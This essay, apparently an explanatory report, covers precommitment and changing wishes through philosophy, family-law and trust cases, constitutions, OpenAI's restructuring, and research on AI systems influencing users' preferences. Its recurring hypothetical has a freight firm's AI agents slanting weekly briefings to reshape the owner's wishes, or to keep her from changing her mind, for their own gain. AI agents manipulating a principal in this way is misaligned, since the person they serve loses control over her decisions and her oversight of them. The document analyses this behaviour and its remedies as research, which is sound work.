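For cases of temptation, Bratman adds a test that looks ahead. It makes sense for someone to keep to a plan if at the end she will be glad she did, and would have regretted giving in. A pianist who performs every night may prefer to have wine with dinner, even though she knows it spoils her playing, but if she refuses it, she will be glad after the show. This test can go badly wrong for the owner because, if the briefings continue, she may be glad for years if she takes the loan and regret it if she doesn't.

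McClennen defends what he calls resolute choice. If the woman who must choose between 60 and 100 pays 5 for a lock that keeps her from taking the 60, she ends up with 95. If she is resolute, she decides on day 0 to wait, waits on day 10 because that was her plan, and gets the full 100. McClennen argues that people who can do this are better off over time than people who judge every choice afresh. A critic can answer that on day 10 she values waiting at only 50, and that having made a plan does not change this. Resolute choice also applies only while things go as she expected, so it lets her reconsider if, for example, a pipe bursts.

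Although these accounts give the owner reasons to keep to her own plan, they don't entitle the agents to refuse her once she has dropped it.

### Choices that change the person who judges them

Bratman and McClennen mostly consider people whose deeper values stay the same, while the philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences that change them. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, some alter what they care about, and becoming a parent can do both. Paul argues that a person cannot work out beforehand what such an experience will be worth to her, because she doesn't know what it will be like or what she will care about afterwards, but that she can still ask whether she wants to find out.

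Handing over a company may be an experience of this kind. The owner could not know what it would be like to own a firm she no longer ran, so any clause based on a guess about this deserves less weight. If she required her signature for layoffs because she expected to miss being involved, and she doesn't miss it, that reason no longer applies. Paul's argument applies less to her debt limit, because she could understand what heavy repayments do to a firm in a bad year without living through the handover.

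Her later approval is not decisive either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that governments may "nudge" people, or steer them toward a choice without removing any options, if those people would judge themselves better off afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein. Suppose a man prefers to stay childless, but the government nudges him into adopting, and he comes to love the child so much that he is glad he adopted. The nudge passes the test, but only because it gave him the values by which he now approves of it. Requiring that he also approve beforehand would rule out this nudge, but Pettigrew argues that the amended test fails in other cases.

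People can even be sincerely glad about a plainly bad decision. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a woman with a virus can conceive now or wait three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She would love that child and not wish for a different one, so she would be glad she hadn't waited, but that gladness is a poor reason not to wait.

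In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew suggests that someone facing such a choice should treat herself as a group of selves with different values. Each self rates the outcomes, and she chooses the outcome with the highest weighted average rating.

Suppose the freight firm can either take the loan and end the fund or keep to the charter. Each self rates the result out of 100. The two future ratings come from different selves, one who has lived with the loan and one who has lived under the charter.

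| Self | Weight | Loan | Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, when she wrote the charter | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Present | 50% | 70 | 50 |
| Future | 30% | 80 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | 63 | 59 |

The loan wins narrowly. If she shifts ten percentage points of weight from her present self to her past self, the charter wins 62 to 58. With her future self's weight fixed at 30%, the options tie when her past self's weight is 25%. She can't derive the right weights from the arithmetic, which also assumes that she can rate the satisfaction of three different selves on one scale.

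The greater problem is that the agents can influence the ratings. Suppose another two years of briefings would lead her future self to rate the loan at 100 instead of 80. The loan's average would rise from 63 to 69, and the charter would then win only if her past self had a weight of more than 32.5%. An organization that can shape its principal's future values can use them to outweigh her past ones. She could give less weight to any self that the agents have shaped, but she would need some other way to recognize those selves. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values may change through outside forces, from within or for no specific reason, and that hardly anyone has considered what such changes mean for autonomy.

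### Embryos, surrogacy and parentage in American courts

Judges have had to decide between a person's earlier and later selves without an agreed theory. Contract law normally favors the earlier self, since a promise that lapsed whenever someone regretted it would be useless. But *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) identifies a group of American cases about family life in which courts protected the later self from the earlier one's agreement.

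In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts couple signed a form at each round of in vitro fertilization. On each form the wife wrote, before or after they signed, that she should have any remaining embryos if they separated. They had twins, then divorced, and she asked for the last four embryos. The court found that the forms were not a binding agreement between the spouses. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement, because no one should have to become a parent against his will.

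Other courts faced similar disputes:

| Case | Earlier agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zummo v. Zummo* (Pennsylvania, 1990) | To raise a couple's children in the Jewish faith | Not enforced |
| *Kass v. Kass* (New York, 1998) | A clinic consent form about frozen embryos | Enforced |
| *J.B. v. M.B.* (New Jersey, 2001) | An alleged oral agreement to use or donate embryos | No binding agreement, and either spouse may change their mind until someone uses or destroys the embryos |
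| *In re Marriage of Witten* (Iowa, 2003) | That a clinic would release embryos only with both signatures | Binding between the spouses only until one of them changes their mind |
| *T.F. v. B.L.* (Massachusetts, 2004) | To help raise a former partner's child | Not enforced |

Some critics of surrogacy contracts reason the same way. The legal scholar Jennifer Gerarda Brown has argued that pregnancy and birth can change a woman so fundamentally that her earlier self cannot bind the mother she becomes. By contrast, in *Baby M* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court listed the harms that enforcing a surrogacy contract could do to the child and the adults.

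The scholarly basis for these rulings comes partly from Anthony Kronman, who argued in 1983 that someone whose goals have changed radically, for instance through a religious conversion, may no longer see any sense in an earlier promise. Forcing him to keep it could then destroy his confidence that he can make lasting commitments. Kronman applied this mainly to promises of personal service, and he still allowed the other party to claim money for the broken promise.

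Matsumura thinks the courts' reasoning is mistaken. The husband in *A.Z.* made one choice about parenthood when he signed the forms and another when he objected, and the court never explained why the second deserved more protection. Its approach also defeats the expectations of the person who relied on the agreement and makes it harder for other couples to plan. Besides, the law lets people make irreversible choices about reproduction, such as sterilization, although some will regret them. These are good objections, but Matsumura acknowledges that the judges had other concerns, including a reluctance to order anyone into a family relationship.

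The owner could not expect the same protection if she had made her debt limit part of a contract with the bank, because borrowing is not an intimate matter and keeping to the limit would not force her into parenthood or any other unwanted role. The rulings show that some judges will respect a competent person's deep change of mind even when somebody else has relied on the earlier wish. But in *A.Z.* and *J.B.* the change followed the breakdown of a marriage, and the courts did not have to consider whether a person who stood to gain from the new wish had deliberately produced it.

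### When the party that gains has produced the wish

Judging by the four versions of the nobleman's story, the strongest candidate for the difference between a reshaped wish and an ordinary change of mind is that the party who benefits from the new wish also produced it. The size of the change doesn't separate the two, since he changed equally in all four versions. Neither does his later satisfaction, since the steward could produce that too. Deception would be a bad sign, but its absence proves little, since in the investment experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI model was about as persuasive when instructed not to deceive.

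The freight firm's agents fit this description fairly well. They write the briefings, and the loan would give them a much larger fleet to run. It is unclear whether AI agents benefit from anything the way a steward does, so the test should use gains that an outsider can check: a larger budget, wider powers, less supervision, or a better score on their targets.

The test catches some innocent cases. If the drivers tell the owner that they would prefer higher wages to the fund, they cause her new wish and profit from it, but she has still learned something true. A surgeon who recommends an operation also earns a fee from it. So an adviser's gain doesn't prove that a wish is worthless, but the owner's approval then needs support from someone who doesn't share in the gain. English law treats large gifts similarly. If someone makes a large gift to a person they relied on for advice, and nothing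 obvious explains it, a court may presume undue influence. Proof of independent advice can help rebut that presumption.

It also misses some cases, since agents with a habit of favoring growth could reshape the owner's wishes without gaining anything. Asking whether the advisers would have told her just as readily about facts that pointed the other way helps with both problems. A good surgeon sends patients home when they don't need the operation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for judging AI systems this way. It argues that it is unclear what aligning a system with someone's preferences means once those preferences change, and that an AI assistant should instead be held to the standards of a good assistant.

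The owner can check part of this herself by rereading the briefings. If the agents gave the case for borrowing far more space than the case against it, they failed the test, even if every figure was correct. She may still be right to want the loan. If an accountant whose fee doesn't depend on the loan reads the supermarket contract and also thinks the firm can safely borrow four times its earnings, she has good reason to treat the wish as her own, even though the agents suggested it first.

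## Founders' instructions in trusts, charities and constitutions

Courts regularly make trustees follow the instructions of people who died decades ago, even though the judges in the embryo cases would not hold a living person to what he had once signed.

Trustees remain bound by a founder's instructions when their own wishes change, mainly because the property was never theirs to use as they like. A settlor, the person who creates a trust, transfers property to trustees, who accept it with conditions attached and must manage it for certain people or for a charitable purpose. The settlor then no longer owns the property and can take it back only if the terms of the trust or the local law allow this. The release puzzle hardly arises, because the person who gave the instruction is not the one who has to obey it.

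If the freight firm's owner had put 30% of the shares into an irrevocable trust for her employees, they would have kept their stake whatever she signed later.

### Deeds and letters of wishes

The trust deed is the binding document. Trustees who spend money in ways it forbids may have to repay the loss themselves. When the wording is unclear, courts look for what the settlor intended.

Living people can sometimes override the deed, though how far depends on the country. Under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can end the trust and take it. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), by contrast, a Massachusetts court refused to let a young man collect early the money his father had left him in stages, at 21, 25 and 30. Most American courts similarly keep a trust going while it still serves an important purpose of the settlor's,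 and charitable trusts can last forever.

Many settlors also write a letter of wishes, which is not binding. The deed might let the trustees divide the income among the family as they see fit, while in the letter the settlor asks them to pay for education first. The trustees should consider the letter but decide for themselves, and the settlor can replace it without any formalities.

Trustees can also fail by being too obedient. In the English case *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees had for years signed whatever the settlor put in front of them. The judge held that the resulting allocations were invalid because the trustees had never really made a decision. The same criticism could apply to the owner's signature at the end of a Monday briefing.

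A letter of wishes has less force than a rule that delays an order, since the trustees can read it, disagree and act immediately. It would do little to protect the owner if only agents who already favored the loan read it. But it is a good place to record the reason for a clause such as a debt limit. Knowing the reason would help an honest trustee see when the limit no longer makes sense.

### When a charity's terms stop working

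Because charities can last forever, many of them eventually have instructions that no longer fit. Courts have two main ways to change the terms.

The doctrine of cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible," lets a court replace a charity's purpose. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), the standard American test at the time required that the original purpose had become impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out, and that the settlor had a more general wish to support charity. The court then chooses a new purpose within that general wish. For example, if a donor left money for a smallpox hospital, a court could let the trustees spend it on other infectious diseases.

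The other doctrine, equitable deviation, keeps the purpose and changes the means. Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* compares two versions from the Restatements, which are influential summaries of American law. Both require circumstances that the settlor did not anticipate. The older version, which Pennsylvania had adopted, also requires that following the instruction would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. The 2003 version instead requires only that the change would further those purposes. The difference matters a great deal because trustees can say that almost any improvement furthers the purpose.

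The owner's debt limit is a means of keeping the firm safe, so a request to raise it would resemble deviation. A request to end the employee fund would be closer to cy-près.

### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia doctor who made a fortune from an antiseptic, bought hundreds of modern paintings when many people still thought them grotesque. In December 1922 he put his collection into a foundation in the suburb of Lower Merion, with an endowment of $6 million. He regarded it as a school and turned away most visitors who weren't students. He spent much of his life feuding with Philadelphia's cultural elite.

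Barnes died in 1951, and courts have since loosened most of his best-known instructions:

| Barnes's instruction | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Admission mainly for students | Litigation by the state opened the gallery to the public in 1961 |
| Five trustees | A judge allowed fifteen in 2004 |
| A gallery in Lower Merion | The same judge allowed a move to central Philadelphia |
| Every painting to stay exactly where it hung at his and his wife's deaths | The move kept the arrangement, but a 2023 ruling allows loans and temporary rehanging |

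The move was the most contested change. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money, partly because Barnes had restricted how it could invest and partly because of decades of lawsuits. Three charitable foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved to Philadelphia and the board grew. The trustees asked for permission under the doctrines of deviation and cy-près.

Judge Stanley Ott agreed to the larger board in January 2004, but not yet to the move. He wanted proof that it was necessary and that no less drastic change would work. He told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling a country estate or art that did not hang in the gallery. In December, after six more days of hearings, he approved the move, though he doubted that the fundraising targets were realistic. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery*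 (2004), he concluded that the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke and probably could not save itself through sales. Under the plan, the trustees would recreate the old gallery inside the new building and keep the gardens in Lower Merion.

Whether the ruling respected Barnes's wishes depends on how broadly one describes them. His stated purpose was to promote education and the appreciation of art, which a solvent gallery in the city could do very well. But if he also wanted to keep the collection away from Philadelphia's establishment, the move defeated his purpose. Goldman finds evidence on both sides. Barnes named Lower Merion as the site, but he never expressly banned a move, and he wrote that if the trust became impossible to run, its assets should go to an institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs. Goldman, who lives about an eighth of a mile from the Philadelphia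 site, also admits to wanting the gallery there but says this should be irrelevant.

Two features of the case are more worrying than the result. First, the donors' conditions created much of the necessity for the move, since a court would almost certainly have refused it without their offer. Second, hardly anyone could argue against the trustees. They officially spoke for Barnes, though trustees in such cases have often never met the founder. The state's attorney general had the authority to challenge them but supported the move before the hearings began, and Ott complained that the office sat "cheering on its witnesses." A group of students could advise the court but had no right to appeal. Later attempts to reopen the case failed because the petitioners had no legal standing, according to Midpage's *In re Barnes Foundation* (2013).

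The same thing could easily happen at the freight firm. A bank might offer the loan only if the owner ended the employee fund, and the agents could then present the offer as a change of circumstances she had not foreseen. If the charter let the agents decide when circumstances had changed, nobody would be in a position to ask whether they had looked for another lender.

Many lawyers thought the Barnes ruling unremarkable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Law Review* (2010) quotes an estates lawyer who said Barnes had imposed restrictions "you couldn't live with." It also notes that judges regularly replace outdated terms. Goldman thinks Pennsylvania's courts were already applying the looser 2003 test in practice.

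### The Buck Trust

A California judge was much stricter with trustees whose problem was too much money. Beryl Buck, who lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, left her estate for the needy and other charitable purposes in that county. When she died in 1975, tax officials valued her oil shares at about $11.7 million. Four years later, Shell bought them for $253 million. Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, the trustee in charge of grants, also served four other counties.

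The foundation's rules let it alter a donor's purposes without going to court, but this "variance power" required a unanimous vote. In January 1984 its committee voted four to two to change the restriction, with one abstention. The foundation then asked a court to apply cy-près, arguing that it had become impracticable and inefficient to spend all the income in Marin. The law professor John Simon supported the foundation, suggesting that Buck might not have wanted the restriction if she had known how much money was involved.

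The judge excluded evidence of greater needs elsewhere, and after nearly six months of trial the foundation gave up and resigned. In August 1986 he refused to lift the Marin restriction, though some other parties still wanted it lifted. The foundation had never claimed that Marin had run out of charitable needs, so the trustees could still do what Buck had asked. The judge also found that she had wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever it was worth. All five of her wills had contained the restriction. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

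The two cases suggest that courts are more willing to change an instruction that threatens to ruin a charity than one that only keeps it from doing more good. By that standard, the freight firm's agents could not drop the employee fund just because trucks would be a better use of the money, though they might be able to suspend it if the firm were close to bankruptcy. This standard can prevent money from going where it would do the most good. Thousands of people in poorer counties might have gained more from Buck's money than people in Marin did. But if trustees could change a gift whenever they found a better use for it, donors' instructions would not bind them.

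### Can a nation bind itself?

Some political theorists use the story of Ulysses to explain a constitution's authority, which cannot rest on ownership because citizens do not hold their country on trust from its founders. Spinoza wrote in the seventeenth century that kings follow Ulysses's example when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the law. Elster made a similar comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, treating a constitution as a way for a society to protect itself against its later impulses.

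Stephen Holmes argued in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that constitutional rules both restrain people and enable them to act. A majority can't decide anything until there are rules about who votes and how to count the votes, just as nobody can play chess without the rules of chess. Settled rules also free later generations to work on other problems. A limit that a majority cannot easily remove may therefore increase what it can do.

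Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. He had calculated from mortality tables that a majority of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about that time. He thought a power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions and corrupt legislators could block repeal even when most people wanted it. Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits from the dead, and that regular expiry would make property insecure and might leave the country without a government for a time.

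Holmes's argument supports Madison, since a generation without inherited procedures could not hold a vote on a new constitution. But it is a much stronger defense of procedures than of particular policies. People need some rule for counting votes, but they can govern themselves without a constitutional limit on public debt, for example.

Jeremy Waldron's objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) uses the example of Bridget, a woman who has long been torn between religious beliefs. She finally chooses one, locks up her books of theological controversy and gives a friend the key, with orders never to return it. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. Waldron thinks the friend should hand it over, because Bridget is neither drunk nor weak-willed, and a friend who refuses is taking sides in her argument with herself. Citizens who disagree with their founders about rights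 are in Bridget's position, since they too may have thought carefully and reached a different view.

This is a strong objection to holding the owner to her charter merely because she now disagrees with it. The objection is weaker if somebody has tampered with the argument, as the Russian nobleman's steward did.

Elster came to doubt his own comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as political opponents and future majorities. He also pointed out that Ulysses had a crew and a mast, whereas a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its commitments. An ugly example of binding others is Article V of the United States Constitution, which barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people, who had no part in making that commitment.

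The owner's case is closer to self-binding, because she wrote the charter for herself. But if she sells the firm or leaves it to her children, her clauses will bind people who never agreed to them, and Jefferson's complaint will fully apply.

### Amendment by delay and supermajority

Most constitutions have no expiry date and can be amended, but the rules for amending them are harder to meet than those for passing ordinary laws. An American amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can block one. Norway's parliament can vote on a proposed amendment only after the next general election, and two-thirds must approve it.

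A delay gives people time to calm down, and an election during that delay means that partly different people make the final decision. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the American constitution uses the same device for a narrower purpose, delaying any change in the pay of members of Congress until voters have had a chance to replace them.

A supermajority protects people against influence only if they form their views separately. Suppose the freight firm had nine directors, and the agents had an even chance of persuading each of them to end the employee fund:

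| Votes needed | Chance of approval if each director decides independently | Chance if all nine rely on one briefing and move together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 of 9 | 9% | 50% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.2% | 50% |

If the directors all read the same Monday briefing and react the same way, a unanimity rule is no safer than a simple majority.

Strict rules also block good changes. The San Francisco Foundation's unanimity rule let two members and an abstainer stop a change that four colleagues wanted, whether or not the change was wise. Still, a rule that makes amendment difficult is easier to defend than a permanent ban, because people who have truly reconsidered can eventually make the change. It also gives opponents time to object, which almost no one had in the Barnes case.

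### OpenAI's founding purpose

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has faced most of these questions in about a decade. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its certificate of incorporation stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person."

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control to raise money. In late 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose. A group of nonprofits and labor leaders petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners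 of misunderstanding the plan and affirmed OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

The two states allowed a revised plan in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and owns about a quarter of it. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), the states secured twenty concessions. The main ones were:

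- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and its directors may consider only that mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a product.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
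- OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before major changes in governance.

The safety rule is the most valuable of these for giving the founding purpose real force, because it sets which consideration takes priority in a conflict. The rule about separate directors is much weaker, because it allows most of the people who are supposed to protect the mission to help run the company too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that the outcome was contrary to the mission but better than the original proposal.

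The parties negotiated these terms, so no judge had to decide whether the original purpose had become impracticable. In effect, the founding text delayed OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's review alone took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and OpenAI made substantial concessions to complete the restructuring.

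Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, tried to enforce its founding purpose in federal court. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring. But she indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI (2025) argued that they had not, and that Musk had no standing to enforce one anyway. At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

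On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, and SFist (2026) noted that an antitrust claim remained unresolved. Federal appeals often take a year or more, so at the end of 2026 a decision on the founding commitments still looks distant. Even if Musk wins the appeal, the case will probably return to the trial court.

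Time limits on lawsuits work badly against gradual change, though they make sense in ordinary disputes because evidence disappears and people need to plan. A founder who sues after the first small step may have little to complain about, but by the time the pattern is obvious it may be too late to sue. The owner of the freight firm would have the same trouble if her debt had risen by a tenth of annual earnings every month.

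### Institutions that never forget

Founding instructions have always depended on people to carry them out, and those people die, retire or come to read the instructions differently. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could end this dependence. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They conclude that people could then create institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They make few claims about how likely this is.

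The argument begins with how founders' instructions are stored. A written text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about new technologies. But an AI system could question founders at length about difficult cases and later answer on their behalf. Engineers can protect such a system against damage by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

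The institution must also keep following what it has stored. AI systems would not age or need successors, but their goals might change as they learned. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that for any new or important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, whose goals would have had no chance to drift. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the answer. The researchers are less sure of this step than of the others, partly because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend.

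The last step is defense. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could copy itself widely enough to survive disasters and stop any rival from overthrowing it. A freight firm has no such power, but it could follow a charter for a few decades without it.

The owner could consult a fresh copy, a system that knew her views on the day she wrote the charter and had never read a Monday briefing. This would appeal to someone worried about reshaped wishes. Such a copy might also have helped Judge Ott, who had to guess what a man dead for fifty years would have done. However, someone still has to tell the copy about the supermarket contract, and if the firm's agents do so, they can slant the explanation as they slanted the briefings. The copy might also change its mind once it knew enough to judge the case, as Barnes himself might have done.

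Such an institution would preserve bad instructions as faithfully as good ones. A perfectly loyal institution would have kept the public out of Barnes's gallery. Article V's protection for the slave trade expired after twenty years, but founders with such an institution could have made it permanent, and no later judge could have reinterpreted it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme version in which the institution prevents all reasoning that might change its values, which would halt philosophy.

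The three authors think it could be good to build institutions that resist every source of change except a few that their founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is much like a constitution that is hard to amend, and it avoids the worst of Jefferson's objection. But it does not solve the problem of the Monday briefings, because an institution that supplies most of what the voters know can follow the amendment rule perfectly and still determine how they vote.

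## What an AI does when it serves only a person's initial wishes

Engineers could build an AI system that acts on a founder's original wishes and gives no weight to later ones. Such a system can still have reason to change what the founder wants, or to keep the founder from changing their mind, even though it seems to avoid the danger of the Monday briefings. It gains nothing from the founder's later approval, so it has no obvious reason to seek that approval.

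Carroll and colleagues begin with an example of a Ulysses contract. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks it to order unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. The assistant's designers have to decide which request it should follow, and the assistant may have helped cause the second one. If its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well.

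### A model in which wishes can change

Researchers who train AI systems by trial and error usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

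The reward function normally stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including beliefs, moods and values. The system's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. In the freight firm, the state would include the debt and the trucks, the actions would include loans and briefings, and θ would be the owner's outlook in a given week.

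Let R(θ; s, a, s′) be the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on a step in which the system takes action a in state s and the world moves to s′. Two possible objectives, each added up over all steps t from 0 to the horizon, are:

- Initial reward: Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Real-time reward: Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on θ. The initial-reward objective scores everything the firm ever does by what the owner wanted on the day of the handover, while the real-time objective scores each week by what she wants that week. Holding the agents to the charter resembles the first objective, and rating them by her satisfaction every Monday resembles the second.

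### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and gives a rating of −100 to a step in which he is shown one. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at 100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his old self. Suppose the original Bob gives a rating of 10 to a step in which the system does nothing, as in a mathematically identical example from the same paper.

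| Horizon | Always influence, by real-time wishes | Always influence, by initial wishes | Do nothing, by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | −1,000 | 100 |

Leaving Bob alone is always best by his initial wishes. Influencing him is best by his real-time wishes whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step.

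A defender of the real-time objective who argues that, if these numbers are right, the system should convert Bob because he will enjoy many good days in exchange for one bad one is assuming that 100 means the same to both versions of Bob. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, the same person rates them 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, but the influenced one rates each option 20 points higher. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 185. The real-time objective therefore favors a policy that neither version wants.

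The original Bob can't protect himself by giving influence a much lower number, say −10,000, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The initial-reward objective handles Bob's case well, but its result is more questionable in an example with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge −100 when she is tired and 100 once she is energized. A system that serves her initial wishes leaves her on the couch, though many people would want it to nudge her. No objective that relies only on the numbers can treat Bob and Diana differently, so somebody has to judge which change is an improvement.

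### Preventing a change of mind

The initial-reward objective protects Bob only because he starts out uninfluenced. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his wishes, the best policy would be to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he later recovered, perhaps after a long talk with his brother, the system would immediately convert him back, even though he would now hate the idea. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because he would sincerely ask for more as long as he was a conspiracy theorist.

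Lock-in can also begin with wishes nobody has tampered with. The paper describes a person and a robot playing a cooking video game in which each soup needs three onions and earns 25 points. At first the person enjoys delivering soups and doesn't care about handling onions, but he comes to like whatever he does. One day he wanders into a corner of the kitchen and sees that he could raise the score by dropping an onion into a pot on his way back. A robot that serves his initial wishes has reason to block him, because if he adds the onion he might start to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer soups. A robot that serves his real-time wishes would instead block the plates until he took up onions, because he could enjoy adding three onions to each soup but delivering it only once.

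The freight firm's agents could end up in the first robot's position. Suppose their designers score them strictly by what the owner wanted when she wrote the charter, but she can still overrule them. A meeting with the supermarket chain might convince her that the firm can safely borrow more. Borrowing above the limit would lower the agents' score, so they would score higher if the meeting never took place or the contract looked riskier than it is. The agents would then slant the Monday briefings toward caution, and a comparison with the charter would show no departure.

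This happens partly because θ includes beliefs, so learning a fact counts in the model as a change in the person who judges. Designers could instead try to hold the owner's values fixed and let her information improve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works if she has learned about the contract but still wants the same things, but it gives no answer if she has come to care less about her drivers, because neither set of values is better informed than the other.

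### Changing a person to satisfy an old wish

Serving a person's initial wishes can also lead the person to stop holding them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step −10. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because by those wishes he is living the best life available to him.

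If each step is a day, Derek's score by his current standards after a year as a poet is about −3,650. The assistant ignores his current judgment, so it would make the same choice if he gave each day −10,000. There is therefore no limit to how badly off he could be by his current standards.

In another example, the assistant can satisfy a man's wish by changing it. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and his daily score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard. His score is −5 by his new standard, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

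Even if a person's later wishes don't count toward a system's score, the system can have a reason to influence them, because they affect what the person does, and the score can depend on that.

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a more careful version of this idea in 2021, while looking for ways to stop AI systems from tampering with their own reward functions. They proposed that a system should judge possible futures by its current reward function. By that standard, it gains nothing directly from having a different function later. In one version, the system plans at each step as if its current function will last, then replans at the next step with whatever function it has by then.

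If the function represents a person's wishes, this works better in some ways than fixing them permanently. The system would respect Bob's recovery if he stopped believing in conspiracy theories, and it would stop pushing Derek toward poetry once he disliked being a poet. But it would already have pushed him into it, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories for as long as he wanted them.

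Everitt and colleagues focused mainly on direct incentives, which exist when a system could change its score by setting the person's wishes itself. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes side effects. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's wishes develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. For example, a system that earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible gains nothing from controlling anyone's wishes, but its behavior may change them anyway. The broader definition fits the owner's case better, because a briefing that changes her mind by accident leaves her with the same loan as one meant to change it.

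### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above. The last two columns show the best policy for Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and for Derek.

| Objective | Wishes that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
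| Initial reward | Those he holds at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have held without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
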